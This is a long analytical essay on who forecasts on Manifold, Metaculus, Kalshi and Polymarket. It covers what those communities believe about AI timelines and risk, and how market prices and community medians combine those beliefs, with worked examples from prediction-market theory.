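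The sample is small, and its members chose to answer a long questionnaire, so it probably overrepresents the site's most devoted users. Casual visitors are unlikely to have seen the survey. This bias matters less when the majority is large. If Manifold's members were evenly split on Newcomb's problem, the survey's result of 129 one-boxers to 13 two-boxers would require one-boxers to be ten times as likely to answer, which is hard to believe. But 50 respondents believed in free will and 43 did not, and if members were evenly split on that, believers would need to be only about 16% more likely to answer. The survey's large majorities therefore probably exist among regular users too, but its close results may only reflect who chose to answer.

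This sample is too small to measure the views of minority groups. A group that makes up 5% of respondents has only seven or eight people in it, and its average opinion would change noticeably if two of them had not responded. The crowd has also changed over time. A frequent Manifold user, answering a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that in the site's early days most of its later top traders either had not joined or did not have enough mana to move prices.

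The survey also counted each respondent once, but users with more mana have more influence on Manifold's prices. The same user estimated that question-writers who were also top traders had about ten times the wealth of the richest question-writers who were not. Some users gained mana in ways that had little to do with forecasting. In a market called Whales vs Minnows, people could win a lot of mana by guessing how the richest members would spend theirs, and one such market accounted for half the profit of the site's top trader at the time. The user reports that the biggest winner then lost it all on bad predictions, and Manifold now hides markets of this kind. Nobody seems to have asked the wealthiest users about their politics or religion, so the survey describes the site's regulars better than it does the people with the most influence on its prices.

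### Metaculus: a known history and unknown members

There is less evidence about who forecasts on Metaculus. The site has had ties to people concerned about AI from the start, through Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and close to effective altruism, has given it grants. By May 2024 the foundation had made forecasting one of its main areas of giving, Astral Codex Ten reported. Some people complained about the decision, and one critic whom Alexander quotes asked how much Metaculus earned from paying clients rather than from grants. Because of its grants, Metaculus has never needed to attract sports bettors to pay its staff, so a crowd that began with people interested in science and AI can stay that way.

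Metaculus's tournaments bring in other people. The contests with RAND and Bridgewater gave policy researchers, students and people hoping for a job in finance a reason to join, whatever they thought about AI. The contest with Astral Codex Ten drew on the blog's readers. Metaculus's membership is therefore probably mixed, and the mix may differ from one question to the next. Someone who came from a blog about AI risk has a more obvious reason to forecast when AGI will arrive than a student who joined for the Bridgewater contest.

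The size of each group is unknown. Metaculus does not seem to publish a profile of its members or a regular count of active ones, although the frequent Manifold user who answered the critic thought the two sites had comparable numbers in 2024. Metaculus also pays some people with strong records, whom it calls Pro Forecasters, to work on selected questions. There appears to be no published account of their occupations, politics or views on AI, or of how much they contribute to the community prediction on ordinary questions.

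No one seems to have published the number of forecasters on a typical AI question, though a researcher could work it out from the totals on each question's page. Those totals would not show the forecasters' backgrounds, such as whether they were AI engineers, retired physicists or students.

Data on the forecasters themselves is scarce, and surveys of LessWrong or Astral Codex Ten readers are a poor substitute. Both communities regularly survey themselves and ask about AI, but most people who read a blog about forecasting don't forecast, and many forecasters don't read the blog. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5,000 readers answer a survey and 300 of them are among Metaculus's 2,000 active members. The survey's averages would mostly describe the 4,700 readers who don't use the site. Looking only at the 300 would help, but it would still miss the 1,700 members who found the site some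 other way, and they are the most likely to differ from the blog's readers.

Surveys of the blog's readers can show what kind of person its recommendation is likely to bring in. To learn about its whole membership, Metaculus would have to survey its own members, ideally when they enter a forecast, so that the survey includes occasional visitors as well as enthusiasts.

### What happened when Manifold offered cash

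If rewards affect who joins a site, changing the reward should change the crowd, and Manifold ran something close to this experiment. In *The Future of Prediction Markets*, a talk at Manifold's 2024 Manifest conference, James Grugett said the company had chosen play money for regulatory reasons. The original idea was that people would write questions and earn a living from the trading fees. The sums so far were modest. He described a user who put 50,000 mana into a market on whether SpaceX's Starship would survive re-entry and made a profit worth $1.40.

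Manifold's sweepstakes copied a method that casino sites such as Chumba already used. Astral Codex Ten explained that customers buy points, receive tokens as a free bonus, bet the tokens and then exchange their winnings for dollars. Manifold called its token sweepcash. Some users accepted that the company needed income, while others worried that a casino atmosphere would make the site's forecasts worse. Growth had been flat, and Chen left in April 2024, though he did not blame the move to cash. He wrote in *Will I regret leaving Manifold?* that the site felt "trapped in local optima", meaning that small changes no longer made it better.

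Sweepcash ran from September 2024 to 28 March 2025. The American presidential election during that period brought 4 million views and 100,000 trades, and monthly mana sales rose from $10,000 to $150,000. Manifold told its investors soon afterwards that "mass market adoption" was now its focus. It planned a "sportsbook for everything", a new app with cash prizes on sports, entertainment and news, and was trying to raise about $5 million.

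According to the same letter, sports was Manifold's third most popular category, after politics and technology, even though the site had gone out of its way to avoid hosting it. This suggests that play money does not attract only people interested in serious subjects.

Sweepcash did not bring Manifold a mass audience. Within months the company reported that sweepcash was used less than expected, that it had made the site more confusing, and that people associated the brand so strongly with play money that they found it hard to adapt. After Manifold ended sweepcash, the company's measures of new-user sign-ups and activity rose for the first time in months.

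This suggests that a site's existing crowd is hard to replace. People who wanted to bet on basketball for money already had sportsbooks, so they had little reason to switch to a site whose regulars argued about AI and Newcomb's problem. But the result is weak evidence about selection in general, because several other things could explain it.

Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ* limited sweepcash to residents of the United States, excluding Washington, D.C., and capped winnings for New Yorkers and Floridians at $5,000 per market. Users had to give their legal name, date of birth, phone number and address, and only selected questions had a cash version. Kalshi no longer needed a workaround like sweepcash.

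The timing also makes the effect of sweepcash hard to judge. Interest in political betting was bound to fall after November with or without it, so a slump in the following months is weak evidence about the effect of cash. The spring recovery also has other possible causes, since the company had released several new features in the three weeks before it wrote to investors.

As it prepared to introduce cash rewards, Manifold also cut the value of winnings donated to charity. From May 2024 a dollar took 1,000 mana instead of 100, so winnings that had once sent $10 to charity would now send $1. Manifold denied that this was a devaluation, because users could donate their existing balances in full before the change, but anyone who joined later to win money for charity had less reason to play. The company was adding a reward for gamblers while cutting one that suited effective altruists, so a fall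 in activity might have come from either group.

None of the letters gives the age, sex or politics of the people who used sweepcash, or how many were new to the site, so they don't show whether the cash markets attracted a few outsiders or only gave the regulars a second currency to bet in. Kalshi's growth after it added sports shows that cash can attract a very different crowd when a company offers cash betting legally, simply and on subjects people want to bet on.

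Each cash market on Manifold shared a page, a question and a comment section with its play-money version, so the same event had two prices at once. A consistent gap between them would suggest that people staking dollars saw or traded the question differently from people staking mana. A small gap would be harder to interpret, because traders in one market could copy the price from the other. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two prices.

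After closing its cash markets, Manifold stopped seeking a mass audience. It said it wanted to become the leading site for AI forecasting and would recruit users from technology and finance, because "casting a wider net" could dilute its membership. It planned to earn money from a job board and from tournaments sponsored by companies in those industries. The concentration of AI enthusiasts on Manifold began with where the founders happened to advertise, but since 2025 the company has also pursued it as its business plan.

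## What each group tends to believe about AI

An unrepresentative crowd can distort a forecast about AI only if its members' beliefs about AI differ from other people's. Manifold's regulars surely discuss AI more than Kalshi's basketball fans do, but that doesn't show which way they would bet. People also hold several kinds of beliefs about AI, which affect different questions.

### Speed, risk, impact and interest

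A prior is what a person believes about a question before weighing the evidence specific to it. If a site asks whether any AI system will pass a difficult mathematics test by December, most traders have a hunch before they read about the test, based on how fast they think AI is improving. Priors about the speed of AI progress matter most for questions on test scores, product launches and the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most mental work).

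Experts also disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers it close to zero. Neither estimate helps predict which company will have the top model at the end of the month.

A prior about impact is a belief about how much AI will change the economy and politics. Someone can expect AI to pass every professional exam within five years and still think hospitals, courts and offices will take decades to make much use of it. That person would buy Yes on the mathematics test and No on a contract about mass unemployment.

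Interest in AI affects which questions people write and how many others answer them, but it isn't a belief about the future, and it isn't by itself a reason to expect skewed forecasts. When a Manifold user complains that half of the trending questions are about AI, that is evidence of interest. It is also weak evidence that users expect AI to matter, because people who read a lot about AI often do so for that reason.

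### The rationalist and tech crowd

LessWrong's readers have surveyed themselves on and off since 2009. In the 2023 census, 425 people gave a year by which they expected AI to do the intellectual tasks that human experts do now. The median was 2030, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2026 to 2035. In the 2024 census, 193 of the 279 respondents gave a usable year for the singularity, a point after which AI would transform the world faster than people could follow. Their median was 2040, the same as in 2023, and a quarter chose 2060 or later.

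The median respondent to the 2024 census put the chance of a global catastrophe at 30%. A quarter said 10% or less, and another quarter said about 65% or more. The question did not single out AI, so the answers may partly reflect worry about nuclear war or pandemics.

These census answers probably come from LessWrong's most active members. Some 27% of respondents had written a post that reached the site's front page, and the census organiser did not believe that this was true of readers in general. Only 28 of 262 called themselves members of the forecasting community, though another 72 answered "sorta". The census is therefore only a rough guide to the people on Manifold and Metaculus.

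*Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a later set of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeated the LessWrong question about expert tasks and got a median of 2035, later than LessWrong's. About 15% of voters expected AI to reach that level by 2030. The forum's median for the singularity was 2038.5, earlier than LessWrong's 2040. The forum's voters therefore expected a shorter gap between the two events, but they were whoever happened to see the polls and may not represent effective altruists in general.

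People who work on AI safety expect both fast progress and serious danger. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security agreed to make their survey answers public. Their median answers were a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 and a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. Younger professionals in the field seem to hold similar views. In a forecasting survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half the participants expected human-level AI by 2030 and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

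Astral Codex Ten has a far larger and more mixed readership. Its *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 participants. Only 12.7% of respondents called themselves rationalists, while 43.6% said "sorta" and 43.6% said no, so it would be wrong to assume that the blog's readers share LessWrong's views. The survey asked about existential risk from AI, but Scott Alexander's summary covers other subjects, such as crime, architecture and Long Covid. Finding the AI answers requires analyzing the data he released, which includes about 5,500 people.

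Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagree about when AGI will arrive. One post on the blog gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defined as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A reader doubted this and offered a bet in which the believer would either win $3,000 or lose $1,000. If the chance is exactly 25%, the bet breaks even on average, since a quarter of $3,000 equals three-quarters of $1,000. Someone who thought the chance was 5% would expect to make $800 by betting against the believer. Both sides knew the same public facts about AI, and nearly all of their disagreement came from their priors about how fast it would progress.

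### People who fear fast progress and people who welcome it

The rationalist and tech crowd also disagrees about whether fast progress is good. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, has written that people in AI safety are splitting into two camps. One wants to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but safely, and the other opposes the race. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him and adds that, to the writer's dismay, most of the money and influence in effective altruism is on the side of racing.

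People who want to slow AI down rarely want to stop it forever. In *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, which had about 30 voters on LessWrong, the most popular option was to pause AI now if the whole world did so. Pausing in one country alone had almost no net support, and voters strongly rejected the option of never building AGI. The poll is tiny and the voters chose themselves, but it suggests that some people who fear AI don't oppose it altogether.

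Accelerationists, who are outside the safety community, want AI to advance as fast as possible and think its dangers are exaggerated. They and the people calling for a pause dislike each other's politics but would bet the same way on many questions. For example, an accelerationist and a worried researcher who both expect AGI by 2030 will buy Yes on a test that AI seems likely to pass soon. They would disagree on other questions, such as whether AI will cause a disaster that kills a million people.

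Worriers and enthusiasts disagree about whether AI is good or bad, but both believe that progress is fast. A site with equal numbers of each could therefore still forecast AI advances years too early, because their opposing biases would not cancel out the one they share.

### What traders believe has to be inferred

Trading records from Polymarket and Kalshi don't show what traders think about AI, so we have to infer their prior beliefs from the kind of people they are, which is risky.

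Travis M., writing for the research organisation Clearer Thinking, reported that in a survey of Americans from October 2025, demographic traits barely explained who worried about AI. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. If the same holds for traders, knowing that one is a 25-year-old man hardly changes the best guess about how much he fears AI. But the survey measured worry, and most of the contracts on offer are about progress. Young men could worry as much as everybody else while expecting much faster progress.

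Occupation might be a better guide to users' views on AI. If Polymarket attracts many software developers, as the ELI Report claims, its users resemble LessWrong's in that respect, since more than half of the respondents to LessWrong's 2024 census worked or studied in computing. Developers are among the people who use AI most at work, which may lead them to expect faster progress, or slower progress if they have spent a lot of time fixing its mistakes. Developers on the two sites may also hold different views, because LessWrong is a forum where people argue about the end of the world, and some developers may join Polymarket just to bet on an election.

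Owning cryptocurrency doesn't clearly indicate optimism about AI. People who put their savings into a new technology probably like new technologies, and they may distrust governments that want to regulate them. But many people who read about AI risk also own cryptocurrency, including 28% of those who took Alexander's survey of his blog's readers. Of those owners, 57% were only speculating, which isn't much of a sign of faith in technology. The rest had used it at least partly for other things, including VPNs, international transfers, donations and drugs. Buying USDC to bet on Polymarket is even weaker evidence of faith in technology than speculating on a coin's price.

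Some of the most prominent people in crypto have also taken the dangers of AI seriously. The FTX Future Fund, the crypto-funded charity that backed Manifold, paid for work to reduce them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, promotes a philosophy called "d/acc", in which the d stands for defence and decentralisation, among other things. He argues that the usual proposals from people who worry about AI would lead to a small world government. He proposes speeding up protective technologies instead, rather than all technology.

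This evidence doesn't prove the guess wrong, because the readers of one blog are a poor sample of crypto traders and two or three rich men are an even worse one. But the guess also combines two separate beliefs, whether AI will be good and when it will arrive. A trader who thinks AI will be wonderful may expect it in 2030 or in 2060, and only the date would affect what they pay for a contract on AGI.

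Sports bettors may have no strong views about AI, and they don't need any to trade the monthly contracts on which model is best. Those without strong views may be careless or overconfident, but they have no particular reason to overestimate or underestimate the pace of progress.

### The public and the experts

Americans worry about AI, though mostly not about extinction. In the survey reported by Travis M., 55% were highly concerned about its effects on society. Out of 16 issues, people worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, a preprint about American attitudes, found that most people reject the darkest views and are more hopeful. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) In an older American poll, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected the opposite. Only 4% thought AI was the most likely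 cause of human extinction, while 42% chose nuclear war.

Comparisons of the public with the rationalist crowd can be misleading when surveys ask different questions. Astral Codex Ten's readers look less worried about AI than the American public in a comparison of Alexander's survey with the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion. But the General Social Survey asked about AI taking over jobs, while Alexander asked about existential risk, and a person can easily worry about the first but not the second.

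AI researchers are an obvious reference group because they know the technology, and many are sceptical of short timelines. In a survey answered by 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In a much larger 2023 survey of published researchers, the middle half of the predicted dates for the full automation of human tasks or occupations ran from around 2045 to beyond 2120. The corresponding range for AGI among the AI safety leaders was 2032 to 2037.

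Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. This doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction as high as 5% and still worry more about scams that are already happening.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey wave held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

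The experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not even odds. The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they gave an 80% chance, and half of 80% is 40%. The table compares the experts' dates with the others.

| Group | When asked | What the question was about | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong readers | 2023 | AI doing the intellectual tasks that experts do now | 2030 |
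| Effective Altruism Forum voters | Later than LessWrong's | The same | 2035 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | A 50% chance of AGI | 2033 |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |

The rationalist and safety groups expect AI to reach this level 12 to 20 years earlier than the panel does, but definitions account for some of the gap. The panel's definition of AGI requires it to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that could do most of what experts do, but remained a mediocre novelist or negotiator, might count as AGI to a LessWrong reader but not under the panel's definition. Someone would have to ask the panel and the other groups the same question to learn how much of the gap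 comes from the definition.

In an earlier wave of the panel, the organisers reported a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and outcompete any human software engineer. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that panelists had predicted what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description, rather than the probability of the scenario. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and still consider a majority for it almost impossible. The organisers changed the wording of the report.

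### Why no group is neutral

Each of these groups, including the experts, came together for reasons that could affect its views, so the experts may not be a neutral baseline for measuring everyone else's bias. One commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the post that reported the summit answers, argues that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to make a career in AI safety. Those who worry mostly about present-day harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

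Researchers who answer surveys are self-selected too. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the methods of the large 2023 survey, compares it with a rival survey that reached 53% more people but had a response rate of only 4%. When so few people reply, those who do may be unusually worried about AI, unusually annoyed by people who worry about it, or just less busy. Superforecasters earn their reputation largely on questions that settle within months or a few years, and that skill might not carry over to forecasts about AI in 2050. The public has the advantage of including everyone, but most people have had little reason to think about when AI will match human experts.

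Some of these groups don't share a single view. In a tournament on existential risks, domain experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Even without the seven people who answered exactly zero and the highest and lowest 5% of answers, the estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%. The median of a group this divided depends heavily on who accepted the invitation.

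Anyone who claims that a venue's forecasts are skewed needs to say which group they are skewed relative to. If a site's crowd forecast put AGI in 2040, that would be ten years later than LessWrong readers expect and ten years earlier than the institute's experts expect, before adjusting for differing definitions of AGI. Both groups could call the site skewed, but each would only be describing how far the site's forecast was from their own.

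We can tell which group was wrong only once the outcome is known. In the 2023 LessWrong census, the median estimate of the chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 by the end of 2024 was 60%. OpenAI released it in August 2025, so LessWrong readers leaned too early on that question, regardless of what other groups believed. But events that really have a 60% chance fail to happen four times in ten, so one miss is weak evidence that these readers usually lean too early.

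## How many beliefs become one number

The number a site publishes depends both on what people in the crowd believe and on how the site combines those beliefs. Suppose 100 people forecast whether some AI system will pass a difficult test by the end of the year. Ninety are hobbyists with $100 each, who put the chance at 60%. The other ten are professionals with $9,000 each, who put it at 30%.

The median forecast is 60%, and the average is 57%. If the same people trade in a market, the price may well settle near 33 cents, because the professionals hold $90,000 of the $99,000 available. The same 100 people could therefore produce 60% on Metaculus and 33 cents on Kalshi, so a gap like this doesn't necessarily mean that the two sites attract people with different views about AI.

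### Why the price follows the money

The 33 cents depends on an assumption about how much each person bets. Economists often assume that traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a strategy gamblers call Kelly betting. A given percentage gain then matters equally to rich and poor, and it takes a doubling to make up for a halving. Such a trader never stakes everything on an uncertain event.

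Take a trader with wealth w who believes the event has probability q and sees a price p. Buying x Yes contracts leaves the trader with w + x(1 − p) if the event happens and w − xp if it doesn't. The trader chooses the x that maximises

q × log(w + x(1 − p)) + (1 − q) × log(w − xp).

At the best x, a little more buying helps as much in the first case as it hurts in the second:

q(1 − p) / (w + x(1 − p)) = (1 − q)p / (w − xp).

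Multiplying out and collecting the terms in x gives

x = w(q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

A trader whose belief is above the price buys Yes, and one whose belief is below it buys No (a negative x). The bet doubles if the trader has twice the money or if the gap between their belief and the price is twice as large.

Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so the price settles where the x values of all the traders add up to zero. The divisor p(1 − p) is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves

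p = (sum of w × q) / (sum of w).

The price is therefore the average belief, weighted by each person's money. In the example it is (9,000 × 0.6 + 90,000 × 0.3) / 99,000, or 32.7 cents. At that price each hobbyist spends about $41 on Yes and each professional spends $750 on No. The hobbyists stake a much larger share of their money because their belief is 27 points from the price, while the professionals' is less than 3 points away.

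Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, derived this result. He and Treich (2017), in *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, write the same price in another way:

p = average belief + (covariance of belief and wealth) / (average wealth).

In the example, the second term is −24 points, which lowers the price from 57 to 33 cents. The term is zero when rich and poor traders hold the same beliefs on average, however unequal their wealth. The concentration of money in a few hundred Kalshi accounts therefore affects the price only if those accounts' owners disagree with everyone else.

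### Manski's objection

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005), the economist Charles Manski questions whether a price reveals the average belief. He assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average winnings and not about the risk of losing. Such a trader puts the whole budget on whichever side looks cheap, even if the advantage is tiny.

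Suppose the price is 30 cents and everyone has $100. A Yes buyer gets 333 contracts, but a No buyer pays 70 cents each and gets only 143. For both sides to hold the same number of contracts, 70 people have to buy No for every 30 who buy Yes. A price of 30 cents therefore means that 30% of traders believe the chance is above 30%, and 70% believe it is below. When budgets are correlated with beliefs, the 30/70 split applies to dollars instead of people.

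This gives the number of people on each side but not how far their beliefs are from the price. If the 70% who bought No think the event is impossible and the Yes buyers put the chance barely over 30%, the average belief is about 9%. If the No buyers put the chance just under 30% and the Yes buyers are certain the event will happen, the average is about 51%. Manski proved that at a price of p, the average belief lies between p² and 2p − p². That range is 25% to 75% at a price of 50 cents, but only 0.25% to 9.75% at 5 cents.

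Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called the paper "something of a red herring", because supporters of these markets claim that the price forecasts the event well, which it can do without equalling the traders' average belief. Manski had not offered a better way of combining the traders' information. This is a fair reply if only accuracy matters, but anyone who blames a wrong price on the traders' beliefs needs to know how the two are connected.

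### The reply and the later work

Manski suggested in a 2004 draft that his assumptions might be the best case for reading prices as probabilities. Wolfers and Zitzewitz argued that these assumptions were the worst case, because few people stake everything they have on a small advantage. They simulated markets with traders who ranged from reckless to very cautious. When beliefs were spread evenly over ten percentage points, the price was typically within a point of the average belief. The gap grew when they doubled the spread, and it was largest for prices near zero or a dollar. Manski's risk-neutral traders always produced the largest errors.

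Wolfers and Zitzewitz also used real data. On the eve of the 2004 American election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents on the betting exchange Tradesports, while about 62% of people in polls thought he was the likelier winner. They worked out which spreads of belief would produce both figures. Under a range of assumptions, the average belief was between 54% and 59%, close to the price. But the calculation assumes that Tradesports' traders thought like the people in the polls, which is in doubt when a crowd is unrepresentative.

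Their larger data set contained about 1.4 million estimates of teams' chances of winning American football games, made by players in a free contest. Real-money prices for the same games were close to the players' average but somewhat further from 50%, as the model predicts if traders are more cautious than the logarithm rule assumes. The gap could also arise because the contest players were not the traders. If some players were guessing, their guesses would have pulled the average towards 50% whatever the traders' attitude to risk.

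He and Treich later proved that, for traders of equal wealth, logarithmic utility is the only kind that always makes the price equal the average belief. When beliefs are spread symmetrically around their average, traders less cautious than this push the price closer to 50 cents than the average belief, and more cautious traders push it further away.

The effect can be large for unlikely events. Suppose beliefs about an AI disaster are spread evenly from 0 to 20%, so the average is 10%. Manski's risk-neutral traders would produce a price of nearly 17 cents, because a dollar buys far more Yes contracts than No contracts, so a few Yes buyers can balance many No buyers. The contract can therefore cost more than the average trader thinks it is worth even if no trader is biased about AI.

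Laboratory evidence suggests that traders' caution may matter less than the theory implies. In *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, Mantovani and Filippin (2026) grouped participants by how cautious they were, gave them private clues about which of two equally likely outcomes was true, and had them trade a contract on it. The groups' caution had no significant effect on prices, but the type of market did. Prices ended up closer to the average belief in a double auction, where people see each other's offers and trade continuously, than in a call auction, where everyone submits orders at once and a single price applies to all. The order books on Kalshi and Polymarket resemble the double auction.

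The participants also moved their beliefs towards the prices they had seen, whether or not those prices were right. Manski had shown that this need not change the price, since a trader who believes 60%, sees a price of 30 cents and lowers their estimate to 50% will still buy. Under the logarithm rule, however, the lower estimate makes that trader's bet smaller. People who defer to the price therefore have less influence on it than people who don't. If people with strong views about AI defer less than professionals do, they will influence the price more than you would expect from how much money they have.

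By the 2005 version of his paper, Manski had accepted the logarithm result and called the interpretation of prices "a subtle matter" that depends on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together. The table shows the results of applying different rules to the imaginary 100 people.

| How the beliefs are combined | Result |
|---|---|
| Median, one vote each | 60% |
| Average, one vote each | 57% |
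| Market, bets that don't depend on wealth | 57% |
| Market, logarithm rule, no trader staking over $500 | 39% |
| Market, logarithm rule, no limit | 33% |
| Market, risk-neutral traders | 30% |

The third row uses another common assumption, called exponential utility, under which a rich trader bets no more than a poor one who is equally cautious, so wealth stops mattering. The fourth row uses the limit that the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, set on each trader's total investment. That limit keeps each professional from betting the $2,000 they would want to at that price, so the hobbyists have more influence.

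### Hedging and news

Traders may also bet for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company gains if AI advances quickly, and might buy No on a milestone as insurance against a slowdown. A formula by He and Treich gives the price when everyone has such a stake. If each trader has $10,000 and would gain another $5,000 from the milestone, and their average estimate of its probability is 40%, the price is 10,000 × 0.4 / (10,000 + 5,000 × 0.6), or about 31 cents. People who expect to lose their jobs to AI would push the price the other way by buying Yes. Stakes that average out to zero and are unrelated to beliefs leave the price unchanged. Few people seem likely to hedge a career with an $8 million leaderboard market, but hedging can put a price well below traders' average belief.

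Prices can also respond too little to news. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs in Prediction Markets*, showed that this happens when traders can invest only a limited amount, or become less cautious as they grow richer. Suppose half the money belongs to people who believe 80% and half to people who believe 20%, so the price would be 50 cents. Before trading begins, a company publishes a result that is four times as likely if the milestone is coming as if it isn't. Someone who started at 50% should move to 80%. The optimists move to 94% and the pessimists to 50%, and under the logarithm rule the price is 72 cents. With risk-neutral traders it stays at 50 cents, even though everybody has become more optimistic, because the optimists' fixed budgets buy fewer contracts at any higher price.

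### What counts on each venue

On Kalshi and Polymarket, a trader's weight in the price formula is the money they have available to bet. Trading the same dollars repeatedly adds to volume but not to this weight, so the share of purchases made by Kalshi's heaviest election traders is a better guide to their influence than their share of volume, though repeated buying inflates it too. Frequent trading can still add influence, because people who watch a market all day can respond to every trade, while a casual user who has already spent $50 can't.

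Money that people keep off the exchange has no weight in the price. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) models traders who give up different returns elsewhere when they buy a contract, so a rich person with good investments may bet little. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) says that prices also reflect fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, a shortage of offers and outdated quotes. These factors are most likely to matter on small contracts, which include most AI contracts.

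On Manifold the weight is mana. Traders also deal with an automatic market maker, a program that is always ready to buy or sell at a price set by a formula, so that a user doesn't have to wait for someone who disagrees. The best-known formula is Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, which Manifold's may not match exactly. Under Hanson's rule, raising the price from p₀ to p₁ costs

b × log((1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)),

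where the number b sets how much money it takes to move the price. With b at 1,000, pushing a question from 50% to 60% costs 223 mana. With b at 100 it costs 22, and one enthusiast can do it on a whim.

*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) splits the error of such a market into three parts. Sampling error arises because the number of traders is limited and each has an imperfect estimate. Market-maker bias arises because each purchase makes the next one more expensive, so people stop buying sooner than they would if they traded with one another, and under Hanson's rule the price stays too close to its starting point. Convergence error is how far the price still has to move because some people haven't traded yet. Raising b reduces convergence error but increases the bias. The paper shows that sampling error disappears as more traders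 arrive, but this assumes that their mistakes are independent. It would not disappear if most of them overestimated the pace of AI progress for the same reason.

A market maker's final price also depends on how people bet. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022) show in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* that if traders keep returning and their bets don't depend on wealth, the price settles at a geometric mean of their beliefs (about 57% for the 100 people). They also cite a result that the price settles at the median if traders are risk-neutral and have limited budgets. A Manifold price may therefore sometimes behave more like a Metaculus forecast than like a Kalshi price.

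If users do bet more when they have more mana, how they got it matters. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that accurate traders grow rich over time, which would make a wealth-weighted price better than a simple average. But *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) argues that because winnings multiply, successful bold bets make a few traders temporarily very rich, and the price drifts away from the average belief.

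Overconfident traders can quickly end up with most of the money by luck. In a made-up case, a thousand users start with 1,000 mana each and are 90% sure of claims that have a 50% chance of being true and are priced at 50%. Under the logarithm rule, each user stakes 80% of their balance, so a win turns 1,000 mana into 1,800 and a loss leaves 200. After three such bets, about 125 users have won every time. Each now holds 5,832 mana and looks like a brilliant forecaster, and together they hold 73% of the group's total. Nearly all of them would go broke over a long run of bets, but questions about AI milestones may settle too slowly for that.

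Shah and colleagues studied this process over many repeated bets in a 2014 conference paper. When traders bet a large part of their wealth, only the most accurate traders survive. When they bet small amounts, less accurate traders can survive indefinitely, and their survival makes the market price more accurate in the long run. This is because even the most accurate trader may still be somewhat wrong, and the other survivors' errors can help cancel that out.

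The Metaculus result depends on how many members hold a view and hardly at all on how strongly they hold it. If the ten professionals learned something that cut their estimate from 30% to 1%, the median would stay at 60%, while the market price would drop from 33 to 6 cents. If instead 41 of the hobbyists lowered their estimates to 30%, the median would fall to 30%, but the price would fall only to 31 cents.

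Because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, members who return often also have more influence than those who forecast once and leave. Suppose a new forecast counts ten times as much as an old one (an invented ratio). If the 90 hobbyists forecast months ago and the ten professionals updated yesterday, the professionals outweigh them by 100 to 90 and the median becomes 30%. The people who update most often are presumably those most interested in the subject, so the Metaculus forecast on an AI question may reflect their views more than their numbers would suggest.

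### From an unrepresentative crowd to a wrong price

Crane and Strumpf use the money-weighted average to work out how much an unrepresentative crowd can distort a price. If the price is such an average, its error is the money-weighted average of the traders' own errors. Suppose the true chance in the running example is 40%. The hobbyists' estimate is then 20 points too high and the professionals' is 10 points too low. Since the professionals have ten times as much money in total, the price is about 7 points too low. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the traders resemble the population. More traders don't help if they all err in the same direction, because the price then settles more firmly on the wrong number.

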